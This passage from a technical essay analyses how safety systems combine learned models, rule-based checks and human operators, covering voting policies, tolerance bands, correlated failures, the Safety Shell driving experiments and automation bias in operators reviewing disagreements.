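The "either" policy, under which the system intervenes if either component calls for it, is the safest policy for the plant but the most dangerous for the vehicle, even though the components are equally accurate in both. Designers who call this policy cautious are assuming that intervening is safe.

The number of assessments per hour also matters. At one an hour, 100,000 assessments take more than eleven years, and "either" produces about five false alarms a week. Operators could check that many, but no plant could shut down that often. At ten a second, 100,000 assessments take less than three hours, and even "both" would brake the car needlessly about every eight minutes on average, though the false alarms would cluster because successive camera images are similar. Automatic braking therefore needs components with far fewer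 false alarms than these, whatever the arbiter does.

A system can also respond differently to different combinations of outputs. At the plant, a lone alarm might alert the operator while two alarms reduce the feed. *DriveMCP* (2026) describes a driver-assistance system that works this way. It scores intervening as the risk minus penalties for intervening and for being wrong. It scores warning the driver separately, with a penalty for tiring the driver with messages. The system intervenes only if intervening scores higher by a set margin and the car has also violated a rule-based safety condition. Otherwise it only gives a message. A mistaken risk score alone therefore can't make the car brake, but the system can do no more than warn the driver about a real danger that the rule doesn't cover.

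The time available can rule out some policies. Doran and Reif work on a machine monitor with 12,000 sensors that must switch the machine off within 10 microseconds, which leaves no time to refer a disagreement to a person. The limit may also exclude some models. In their tests on images of digits, the more accurate type of network needed at least 328 microseconds per image on their hardware, and the less accurate type needed 8. They would have machine learning anticipate a failure and shut the machine down early, so that a wrong prediction affects only availability.

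If the components or the people can't settle a disagreement in time, the system needs a default. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026) proposes one for vehicles and robots that share a space. If they haven't agreed on compatible movements by the deadline, each enters a condition its designers chose beforehand, such as braking, hovering or slowing down. Having several conditions to choose from is useful, because slowing down on a motorway is safer than stopping.

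### Adding a third component

With three components, there is always a majority on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the plant adds a third component that misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms in 2% of normal situations, again independently. The majority misses a fault when at least two of the three components miss it, which happens for about 3 of the 100 faults. It raises about 79 false alarms. Both figures are lower than the model's alone, and no person has to resolve disagreements.

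The gain depends entirely on the third component's independence. If the plant installed a second copy of the model, the two copies would always outvote the rule, and the system would miss 5 faults and raise 1,998 false alarms, just like the model alone. For real models, the Liaison Council similarly considers it difficult at present to gain reliability by using several ML components, so when models work together, it assesses them as one.

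Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, are more hopeful, but they set demanding conditions. They require at least three components that differ in their inputs or in their design (different models, training data and development teams). Each component must also detect its own errors and stop its output when it does. They base the idea on the car standard ISO 26262, under which three or more independent faults occurring together need no further safety measures. That reasoning fits a system that fails only when all three components are wrong, but a majority vote fails when two are wrong.

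Majority logic comes from hardware engineering, where the reliability figures are easier to justify. If each of three identical channels works with probability p, at least two of them work with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is 0.97 at p = 0.9, which is better than one channel, but 0.35 at p = 0.4, which is worse. A two-out-of-three vote and a single channel are equally reliable at p = 0.5, so an ageing system without repairs eventually does better with one channel.

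In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) calculated the survival probability of systems with different combinations of sensors and processing units, assuming one failure per 10,000 hours for each processing unit and one per 100,000 hours for each sensor. Systems that needed only one working unit of each kind survived longest, but they can't use a majority to detect which unit has failed. Two-out-of-three voting provides that check, but the system's survival probability fell below that of a single sensor with a single processing unit during its service life. With four processing units, two of which had to work, this happened much later.

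These results concern parts that fail permanently, but an ML component can run as designed and still be wrong about an image. According to an analysis that Hanselaar and colleagues cite, faults caused only 14% of the cases in which automated cars had to stop driving automatically during tests, while 69% came from limitations of functions that were working as designed. The hardware calculation doesn't cover these limitations, and adding a third processor that runs the same model wouldn't reduce them.

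### Should the rule have the last word?

"Rule priority" can mean two things. It can mean that the system always acts on the rule's alarm, even if the model raises none. For plain alarms, that is compatible with also acting on the model's alarms, which is the "either" policy. Or it can mean that the system also ignores alarms that only the model raises. In the example, it would then miss the 19 faults that only the model detects.

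The Liaison Council's definition of an external safety mechanism comes close to this second meaning. Such a mechanism stops the ML component's output if it leaves a certain range or is inconsistent with another system's output. That makes sense when the model controls a valve, but when the model gives early warnings, the mechanism could suppress the warnings the plant bought the model for, such as the alert about the clogged cooling line.

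The case for giving rules priority is strong when the system controls equipment. Aksjonov and Kyrki do this for the emergency brake in their simulated car. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* sets a fixed order of priority, with commands from people and emergency stops first, then certified collision avoidance, coordinated tasks, and efficiency and comfort last. A learned policy may rank the actions that remain possible, but it cannot override the certified safety monitor.

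*GURU* (2026) describes a similar design for a nuclear reactor, in which a physical model checks every proposed movement of the control drums. If a movement would break a temperature or reactivity limit, the system discards it, applies the conventional protective action and calls a person. The paper also recommends that engineers report the learned model's accuracy separately from how well the whole system stays within its limits, since a controller that is accurate on average can still propose a movement that should be blocked. The complete design is a research target, so no one has measured how often it would block a good proposal.

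Morikawa and Matsubara also argue that if a safety monitor is sufficiently independent of the ML component, engineers can treat the component as unrelated to safety and build only the monitor to the required integrity level. This is much simpler than proving that a trained model is dependable, but it works only if the monitor covers the dangerous situations.

Uncertainty about the model's error rates also favours the rule. In the example, an alarm from the model alone was more credible than one from the rule alone, but this reverses if the model misses more than about 11% of faults. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 11%, a plant needs a record of 26 independent faults, all caught by the model. A model that really misses 5% of faults has only about a one in four chance of catching all 26. Most plants therefore couldn't tell which alarm is more credible. If a change at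 the plant raised the model's miss rate to 50%, always following the model would miss 50 faults, while always following the rule would still miss 20.

One objection to rule priority is that the rules may be flawed. Aksjonov and Kyrki themselves write that universal hand-written rules are extremely complicated to design and prone to hidden errors. Hanselaar and colleagues object to two well-known sets of driving rules, one of which is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS prescribes minimum distances between vehicles and makes a car brake or take similar action when it would otherwise violate them. It assures safety if every vehicle follows it, but human drivers won't. In complex traffic, reducing the risk may require manoeuvres that such simple rules don't allow, such as steering around an obstacle. If the rule's own sensor data falsely show an obstacle, the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

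These objections are much weaker for the reactor than for the car, because closing the reactor's feed valve is nearly always an acceptable response. Letting the rule override the learned component is sensible when the rule's action is safe in every situation that might trigger it. Otherwise, the system needs something better than the rule's fixed action.

### When the outputs are numbers

Temperatures, unlike alarms, almost never match exactly, so the arbiter needs a *tolerance band*, the difference below which it treats two outputs as equal. Suppose the model estimates the reactor temperature from other readings, a sensor measures it directly, and each has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C. With a band of 3 °C, the two will differ by more than the band in about 3.4% of checks even when nothing is wrong. At one check a second, that is around 120 needless disagreements an hour.

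A wider band reduces the number of needless disagreements but hides small real differences. Alternatively, a *persistence timer* ignores a disagreement until it has lasted for some time. If the reactor's arbiter requires five checks in a row outside the band, and the errors at successive checks are independent, a needless disagreement occurs only about once in nine months. Errors that drift slowly last for many checks, so needless disagreements would be more frequent in practice. The timer also delays the response by several seconds. The reactor may tolerate that delay, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 m in five seconds.

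*Latching* means that a response stays in force after its cause has gone, until someone resets it or a stricter condition holds. A reactor trip should normally latch. Otherwise the pressure would fall once the feed valve closed, the valve would open again, and the pressure would rise back to the trip point. But latching a car's emergency stop would leave the car standing in traffic after a brief false detection.

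Without such a delay, an arbiter can switch between two sources several times a second. If the model recommends a feed of 38 litres a minute and the rule-based controller recommends 20, the valve will keep moving between the two. A stricter condition for returning control helps, as in the braking example earlier. The robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also takes into account how long the safe controller has been in control before switching back.

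Blending the two outputs avoids the abrupt change that switching between them can cause. In *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026), one conventional controller follows a planned route and another steers towards gaps between obstacles. An arbiter outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of each in the final command. A safety monitor can override the result if the vehicle gets too close to something or the sensor data fail a check. The arbiter is a small neural network, so it needs the same kind of evidence as any other ML component, even if the two controllers are easy to analyse. This also makes the safety monitor more important.

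What the arbiter compares also matters. Hanselaar and colleagues describe a vehicle design that compares two perception systems' pictures of the surroundings and stops the car when the pictures differ. Two such systems constantly differ in ways that don't matter, such as the exact position of a parked car across the road. Checking whether the planned path is safe in both pictures ignores these differences and still catches the dangerous ones.

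### The Safety Shell experiments

Hanselaar and colleagues build their own arbiter on that check. Their *Safety Shell* runs two or more complete driving systems, called channels, in parallel. Each channel has its own picture of the surroundings and plans its own path. Every 0.1 seconds, the arbiter tests each path against every channel's picture. It calculates the *last safe intervention time*, which is how long the car could stay on that path before emergency braking would come too late.

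In the experiments, a path counted as safe if this time was at least 1.9 seconds. The arbiter then worked as follows:

- If a preferred channel had a safe path, the car switched to it, but only if at least 2 seconds had passed since the last switch.
- If the current path became dangerous, another channel with a safe path could take over. The most preferred channel could do so when 1.8 seconds remained, the next at 1.5 seconds and the third at 1.0 second.
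- If no channel could take over and only 0.4 seconds remained, the car braked as hard as it could.

The staggered times give the current channel a chance to correct itself. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest estimating these times from braking distances. At 20 m/s, a car needs 57.1 m to stop when braking at a fairly comfortable 3.5 m/s², and 25 m at 8 m/s². At that speed, the car covers the 32.1 m difference in 1.6 seconds, so a channel meant to brake comfortably must take over about 1.6 seconds before the last safe moment. All these times are shorter than the 1.9 seconds that define a safe path, so the car never leaves a safe path for safety reasons and two safe channels can't keep replacing each other.

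In one simulated case, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second correctly placed the pedestrian at the kerb. The arbiter calculated that 1.6 seconds remained and left the first channel in control. One step later, with 1.5 seconds remaining, the second channel took over and drove on safely.

The team compared six designs in Matlab, a programming environment for technical simulation. They introduced errors such as missed objects, misplaced objects, wrong predictions, dangerous paths and "ghost" pedestrians that did not exist, and ran most tests at every whole speed from 8 to 25 m/s. The designs were:

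- a *single channel* without any check;
- a *monitor* with its own picture of the surroundings, which triggers an emergency stop;
- a *merged view*, in which the main planner uses only space that both pictures show as free;
- an *RSS design* with two additional pictures, any of which can trigger rule-based braking;
- the Safety Shell with *two channels*;
- the Safety Shell with *three channels*, the third of which could drive at no more than 50 km/h.

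Every design except the single channel avoided all collisions when only the first picture missed an object. These designs differed in whether the car reached its destination and in what happened when two pictures missed the same object.

| Design | One picture misses object: reached goal | Two pictures miss object: collisions | Two pictures miss object: reached goal | Ghost pedestrian in lane: reached goal | Ghost pedestrian in lane: peak braking |
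|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0% | 100% | 0% | Not affected | Not affected |
| Monitor | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Merged view | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.6 m/s² |
| RSS design | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |

The ghost pedestrian shows the drawback of a fixed response most clearly. The monitor and the RSS design braked unnecessarily at 8 m/s², while the merged view and the Safety Shell let a full planner drive around the supposed pedestrian. The merged view is a version of "take the more cautious output", and it did well here because it combined the two views of the scene before planning instead of overruling a finished plan. But it had no second planner for normal driving, so the car had to stop every time the main planner produced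 a dangerous path despite correct perception. The two-channel Safety Shell always reached its goal in that situation.

In a further test, the missed object appeared in the second picture only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before the expected collision. The two-channel Safety Shell crashed less often than the monitor at every detection time, because it could brake while steering around the object. The Safety Shell did about as well as the merged view.

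The comparison favours the Safety Shell in that it had two or three planners capable of continuing the journey, whereas the other designs had one. The results therefore reflect the extra planners as well as the arbiter. However, the team gave every channel the same accurate predictions of movement up to 3 seconds ahead, except where they had introduced an error. These shared predictions probably made the simpler safety channels of the rival designs look better than they otherwise would.

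The two-picture test had zero collisions largely because the third picture was always correct. On a real road, fog or glare that makes two channels miss a pedestrian may affect the third as well. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap, so the simulations can't predict how often a third channel would be right when the first two are wrong.

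## When the two agree, is it safe to act automatically?

The rule in the Liaison Council's illustration lets the system act automatically when the components agree. Agreement is evidence of a correct output only to the extent that the components fail for different reasons, because components that make the same mistake also agree. For example, two operators who read the same broken thermometer will agree on the wrong temperature.

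### The chance that both fail

In the example with 100,000 assessments, the model misses 5% of faults and the rule misses 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that both miss the same fault, but this is only valid if the rule does no worse on the faults that the model misses than on the rest. In general,

chance that both miss = model's miss rate × rule's miss rate + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the two components tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that 20 of the plant's 100 faults begin during start-up, when all the readings are unsettled. The model misses 21% of the start-up faults and 1% of the others, while the rule misses 60% and 10%. Their overall miss rates are still 5% and 20%. If the misses are independent within each group, both components miss 20 × 0.21 × 0.60 = 2.5 of the start-up faults and 80 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1 of the others. That makes 2.6 faults in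 100 instead of 1, so the covariance is 0.026 − 0.01 = 0.016.

Here the two components are unconnected, but they fail together because the same faults are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this in the 1980s for programs that separate teams write to one specification. They assumed that an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. The covariance between two programs' failures then equals the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart is therefore not enough to make their programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, explain the hard inputs partly by gaps in the specification, which programmers with similar training tend to fill in the same wrong way.

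Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions built by different methods. Different inputs may be hard for each version, so the covariance can be negative. If the rule caught every start-up fault and missed 25% of the others, its overall miss rate would still be 20%, but only 0.2 faults in 100 would get past both components. This is a good reason to pair a model with a rule rather than with a second model. The reactor's slow clogging and sudden valve jam are an extreme case, since each component catches the fault that the other misses.

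### What a small correlation does to the example

It is easier to compare covariances after converting them to correlations. For miss rates p and q,

correlation = covariance / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

For the model and the rule, the square root is 0.087, so a correlation of 0.2 adds 0.017 and raises joint misses from 1% to about 2.7%. A correlation of 0.2 is higher than it sounds, because the maximum with these miss rates is 0.46, at which the rule misses every fault that the model misses. At 0.2, the rule misses 55% of the faults that the model misses, compared with 20% if the errors are independent.

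Joint false alarms are even more sensitive to correlation. If errors are independent, the two components produce 76 joint alarms during real faults and 20 in normal situations, so a joint alarm is real 79% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1 between their false alarms, the 20 joint false alarms become 159, and only 32% of joint alarms are real. The increase is so large because independent false alarms at rates of 2% and 1% almost never coincide, so even a weak common cause can produce more joint false alarms than chance does.

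An arbiter that calculates a probability can hide this problem. Cheng and colleagues list common rules for combining outputs, including Bayes' rule for combining independent probabilities. In the example, 4.5% of all the model's alarms and 7.4% of all the rule's alarms are real. When both raise an alarm, Bayes' rule gives a 79% probability that it is real. The arbiter would still display 79% if the true probability were 32%, because the correlation is not among its inputs.

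When both components are silent, a fault is present in about one case in 97,000 if their misses are independent, and in about one in 35,000 if the misses have a correlation of 0.2. Both figures are reassuring, mostly because faults are rare. When the model alone is used and is silent, the figure is about one in 20,000. Adding the rule therefore lowers the risk by a factor of about five if the misses are independent, but by less than two at a correlation of 0.2.

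### How a model and a rule come to share failures

The model and the rule in a plant look very different, but they usually have much in common upstream.

- *One sensor.* Scale on a shared temperature probe misleads both a limit and a model. Two sensors can also have the same blind spot. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, report on the TIGARS project, which tested a self-driving golf cart with a camera-based learned detector and a laser scanner as part of its safety monitor. In laboratory tests, the scanner failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or measured its distance badly, although it was there partly to cover that area. The problem had not appeared in the project's simulator.
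- *One preprocessing step.* Plant software may fill a gap in the data by repeating the last good value. If a probe fails, both the limit and the model then receive a steady, normal temperature.
- *Training labels from the rule.* If engineers count every hour without an alarm as normal operation, the model will train on the slow faults that the limits missed and learn to accept them. If the test data have the same labels, the model will also look more accurate than it is.
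- *One mistaken requirement.* Engineers who wrongly believe that the cooling water never exceeds 25 °C may set the limits accordingly and also leave warmer days out of the training data.

The first of these causes can defeat even three sensors of the same kind. Flight 888T in November 2008 is an example, though it involved no machine learning. The aircraft was an Airbus A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. The flight control software uses their readings to prevent a stall, which happens when the angle is too large.

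*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two investigators at BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reports that someone rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the accident flight without protecting the sensors. Water inside two of the sensors froze during cruise, and both stuck at the same value. According to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, they did not move again.

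The two sensors matched because both had frozen during the same steady flight. Their readings became badly wrong only when the aircraft slowed down and its angle increased. At about 4,000 feet, the pilots reduced speed to check that the stall protections would activate, but the frozen sensors had disabled those protections and made the display show the wrong speeds for their activation. A stall warning sounded close to the expected stall angle, which indicates that the third sensor was working. The pilots then lost control, and all seven people on board died.

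The security company Pen Test Partners describes this kind of failure in a separate incident on an Airbus A321, where two sensors stuck in position and the voting algorithm discarded the valid reading from the third. Flight 888T fits the same pattern, though the accident also had other causes. The crew improvised the check at low altitude, and the Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the official report, lists their lack of training and experience in such flights among the contributing factors. The sensor failure still shows the limits of comparing values, because two frozen sensors agree at least as well as two healthy ones. Checking whether each reading still changed with the aircraft's speed and pitch could have identified the frozen pair.

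### How often programs fail together

Most of the evidence on dependent failures comes from ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the results hides the errors of any one version. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

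Bloomfield and colleagues combine these results with data from a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. They report that using two different programs makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average, which means that when the first program fails, the second also fails in roughly 1% to 10% of cases. That is a large benefit, but if each program fails once in 10,000 demands, using two would make failure 10,000 times less likely if their failures were independent.

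Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different agents helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents.

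The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The agents made this mistake in all three programming languages, so translating a program doesn't correct a misunderstanding of the problem.

Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, because the mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that difference came from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for the others is about 173. Voting limited the effect of this outlier, since no group of three failed more than 419 times, but it did little about the mistake that many programs shared. About 32% of the groups failed at least once, and those groups averaged 416 failures,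 close to the maximum. The programs were ordinary code written by learned systems, so the experiment is most relevant to plants that might use AI to write a second version of a rule.

### How often learned models fail together

Doran and Reif's handwritten-digit tests provide joint error rates for trained networks. The table compares the mixed pair described earlier with two pairs of similar networks. The correlation and the share of repeated errors are calculated from their results. Both are minimums because they exclude images on which the two networks gave different wrong answers.

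| Pair of networks | Error rates | Same wrong answer | If independent, at most | Better network's errors that the other repeated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the simpler type | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.024% | 74% | 0.72 |
| Two of the more accurate type | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.002% | 50% | 0.46 |
| One of each type | 1.60% and 0.42% | 0.19% | 0.007% | 45% | 0.23 |

Mixing the types gave the lowest correlation. Even so, the simpler network, which was wrong on only 1.6% of all images, repeated almost half of the more accurate network's errors. Using different training data also helped only slightly. Doran and Reif trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data and added their scores. The combination got 99.57% of images right, compared with 99.56% for the better network alone. With two other designs, the gains over the better network were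 0.06 and 0.12 percentage points.

These networks are small and the task is simple, so the exact correlations won't carry over to a plant or a car. But they suggest the 0.2 in the example is not especially pessimistic. A rule could do considerably better than a second network if it uses different sensors, but it might not if it uses the same ones.

The strength of agreement as evidence also depends on the number of possible outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues report studies of character recognition from the late 1990s, which found that the benefit of diversity depends on whether simultaneous failures are identical. If two networks both misread a 4, one may output a 7 and the other a 9, and the arbiter can detect the disagreement. A plain alarm is either on or off, so two alarms that are wrong about the same situation always agree, and the arbiter cannot detect the error by comparing them.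 Agreement between two temperature estimates is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two alarms, as long as the tolerance band is narrow.

Newer research offers better ways to measure how much a second component contributes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines *redundancy effectiveness* as the improvement from majority voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. The same idea works for the plant if the arbiter acts on either alarm. With independent failures, adding the rule would cut the missed faults from 5 to 1. At a correlation of 0.2 it cuts them only to 2.7, so the effectiveness is about 56%. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two metrics for systems that run several object detectors. Designers still have no general table of correlations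 to look up. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) limits its conclusions to the models and datasets it studied and presents itself as a starting point for further work.

### A bound for three subsystems

Some designers argue that subsystems based on different technologies are close enough to independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, makes this argument precise. Its target for a self-driving car is fewer than one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours. Because showing this directly would take about a billion hours of recorded driving, the paper proposes three subsystems, such as a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, with a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous.

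The vote misses a danger only if some pair of subsystems misses it, and there are three pairs. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and each pair fails together at most c times as often as independent subsystems would, then

chance of a miss ≤ 3 × c × p².

The same bound applies to false detections of danger, so the chance of either mistake is at most 6cp². If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake at most once in 100,000 hours and c is 1, that means at most 0.6 mistakes in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of data is enough, with each subsystem tested separately.

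The algebra is correct, but the target can be met only if c is at most 1.7. For two subsystems with the same error rate p, c is roughly 1 + correlation / p, so a given correlation raises c more when errors are rarer. With p at one in 100,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 1,000, and the bound rises to 600 times the target. Even in the most favourable case, the actual rate would be 100 times the target. Meeting the target would require a correlation below about seven in a million.

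Separate tests of the subsystems don't measure c. If the team ran all three subsystems on the same 100,000 hours and found no joint mistake, it could only claim with 95% confidence that such mistakes happen less than once in about 33,000 hours. The saving in test data therefore comes from the assumption about c, which the paper supports with examples rather than measurements. Radar works in bad weather but has trouble with irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite problem. Fog may cause different kinds of mistake, making a camera miss an object and a laser scanner detect one that isn't there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car would drive slowly in such fog, so a needless emergency stop would be less dangerous.

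These are good reasons to use different sensors, and they make a low correlation plausible, but they concern only weather and materials. Different sensors may not help if nobody told any of the three development teams that a lorry can lie on its side across the road. Bloomfield and colleagues more cautiously advise against assuming independence and recommend basing the failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

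### Conditions for acting without a person

Acting automatically on agreement means intervening when both components raise an alarm and carrying on when both are silent.

Intervening automatically is reasonable if the equipment has a safe state and a mistaken intervention does little harm or is easy to undo. At one assessment an hour, independent errors in the example would cause fewer than two false joint alarms a year. With a correlation of 0.1 between false alarms, there would be about fourteen. A plant could probably tolerate fourteen temporary reductions in feed a year, but not fourteen complete shutdowns or ruined batches. Designers should also check that the action can actually be reversed. A single brake command brought the TIGARS golf cart to a complete halt, even if its target speed rose again before it stopped, so one mistaken measurement was enough to stop it.

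If the plant keeps running with a fault that both components missed, the damage may be permanent by the time anyone notices. Their agreement that all is well should therefore not be the plant's only protection. An interlock with its own sensors can add protection, provided it covers the kinds of fault that the two components tend to miss together.

The plant also needs to measure how dependent the errors are. This is fairly easy for false alarms, since the expected number of joint false alarms in the example is 20 if the errors are independent and 159 if their correlation is 0.1. Joint misses are much harder to measure. Among 100 faults, the expected numbers are 1 and 2.7, and chance could easily hide that difference. Among 500 faults, they are 5 and 14, which is enough to tell the two cases apart most of the time, but few plants have 500 recorded faults. Any such measurement also stops being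 valid when someone retrains the model or changes the rule.

A more basic gap in the records is that a fault both components miss appears only if it later causes trouble. Staff investigate alarms and disagreements, but they have no reason to investigate an hour with neither. Unless someone deliberately checks cases where the components agreed, the plant will underestimate how often they are wrong together.

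A small audit of joint alarms is enough to show whether the errors are independent. If staff establish what really happened after 20 joint alarms, they should find about 16 real faults if the errors are independent and about 6 if the correlation is 0.1. They can start the audit while a person still approves each intervention.

Random checks find almost nothing when both components are silent. With the start-up faults described earlier, about 97,000 silent assessments contain 2.6 hidden faults, so checking 1,000 of them at random would find 0.03 on average. Checking cases where both components are likely to be weak is far more effective. If 2,000 of the silent assessments come from start-ups, checking 1,000 of those would find 1.3 hidden faults on average. Staff can also look up what both components reported in the days before every breakdown, interlock trip or discovery of a worn part during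 maintenance.

The checks need evidence that the components didn't use, such as a laboratory sample, a hand-held thermometer reading or a look inside the pipe. An auditor who only reviews the recorded sensor data could repeat the error. On flight 888T, comparing the recorded values of the first two sensors would only have confirmed that they agreed.

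## When should a person decide, and how well do people do it?

Under the referral policy, the arbiter passes every disagreement to a person. That person becomes another component of the combined system, with an error rate, a workload limit, and a response time.

### An operator who makes mistakes

In the example of 100,000 assessments, the model and the rule disagree in about 2,980 cases, of which only 23 are real faults. Suppose an operator judges 90% of these referrals correctly, whether or not the fault is real. The operator dismisses 2.3 real faults, and both components miss one more, so the system misses 3.3. It also acts on about 316 false alarms: 20 that both components raise and 296 that the operator wrongly confirms. Following the model alone would miss 5 faults and produce 1,998 false alarms.

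An operator who is right 80% of the time brings the totals to 5.6 missed faults and 611 false alarms. At 70%, the totals are 7.9 and 907. If the operator is right less than about 83% of the time, the system misses more faults than the model alone, although it still produces far fewer false alarms.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the operator. Someone who dismissed every referral without looking would be right 99.2% of the time and would miss all 23 faults. A more realistic operator, who has learned that most referrals are harmless, might recognise 97% of the false alarms but only 60% of the faults. That operator is right in 96.7% of cases, yet the system misses 10.2 faults, three times as many as with the operator who was right 90% of the time. A plant therefore has to measure the operator's error rate on faults separately from the error rate on false alarms.

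Workload matters as well. One machine with hourly assessments produces about five referrals a week, but an operator who looks after 100 such machines receives three an hour. Suppose that a check takes 15 minutes on average, so the operator can complete s = 4 an hour, and that referrals arrive at random at a rate of a per hour. If the length of the checks also varies at random (with an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives

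average wait before a check = a / (s × (s − a)),

share of referrals answered within t hours = 1 − e^(−(s − a) × t).

The table assumes that the operator is right 90% of the time and that an answer is useful only if it comes within an hour. If no answer comes by then, the system either does nothing or reduces the feed. The last two columns give missed faults and false alarms per 100,000 assessments.

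| Referrals per hour | Average wait | Answered in time | If the default is to do nothing | If the default is to reduce the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 95% | 4.3 missed, 301 false | 3.2 missed, 448 false |
| 2 | 15 min | 86% | 6.1 missed, 276 false | 3.0 missed, 676 false |
| 3 | 45 min | 63% | 10.9 missed, 207 false | 2.5 missed, 1,295 false |

At three referrals an hour, the operator is busy only three quarters of the time, but more than a third of the answers come too late because referrals bunch together. If the operator halves the time per check and accuracy falls to 80%, nearly every answer arrives in time. When the default is to do nothing, the system then misses 5.7 faults instead of 10.9. Real referrals would probably bunch more than random ones, since a fault in a shared cooling supply could cause disagreements on many machines at once, and the operator would then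 be most rushed when a fault is most likely.

### Why referred cases are harder than average

The 90% in the example is probably too high if it comes from a test on ordinary cases. When the components disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and these cases are often hard for people too.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and that a second person breaks the tie if they differ. The team tested this design on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and online reviews. They calculated how it would have worked from judgements that people had made without AI. The design was more accurate in all ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

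When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47%. Since the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, the second person was right in about 62% of them, about the same as always following the AI. These results suggest that a competent person does not necessarily improve on the automatic policies, though they are averages over very different tasks, and a tie-breaker may still be worthwhile where one kind of error does more harm than the other.

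People who received the AI's advice tended instead to keep their first opinion, so when correct advice contradicted it, they adopted the advice in only 34% of cases. However, they rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases.

Real faults are rare, which adds to the difficulty. Even with the 90% operator, only about one in 15 confirmed referrals is a real fault. Staff who repeatedly open up a machine and find nothing have some reason to doubt the next warning.

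*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for independent evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review for nuclear safety assessors, distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. Pilots in one set of cockpit simulations shut down an engine after a false automatic alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

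Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. Stein cites a randomised study of clinicians in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference. In several other studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated guidance.

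People can get worse at these decisions with practice, as well as better. Stein argues that people check a reliable system less and less, and that skills they no longer use decline. If an operator receives five referrals a week and one in 130 is a real fault, they would see a real fault about once every six months. Meanwhile, the components handle the routine cases that might have taught the operator what a fault looks like.

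### When two automated aids conflict

In most research on automation bias, people get advice from a single source. A referral gives them two sources that contradict each other, which might make them more cautious.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. All participants saw an AI recommendation. Half also saw two assessments, one from the photographs and one from the technical data. The same model produced all three in separate runs. The recommendation was right for 75% of the cars on which the two assessments agreed and 75% of those on which they conflicted.

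Participants overrode wrong recommendations about as often when they could see that the assessments conflicted (46.7%) as when they could not (46.2%). Seeing that the assessments agreed reduced the share of wrong recommendations they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%, but they also accepted more correct ones, so their overall accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 points.

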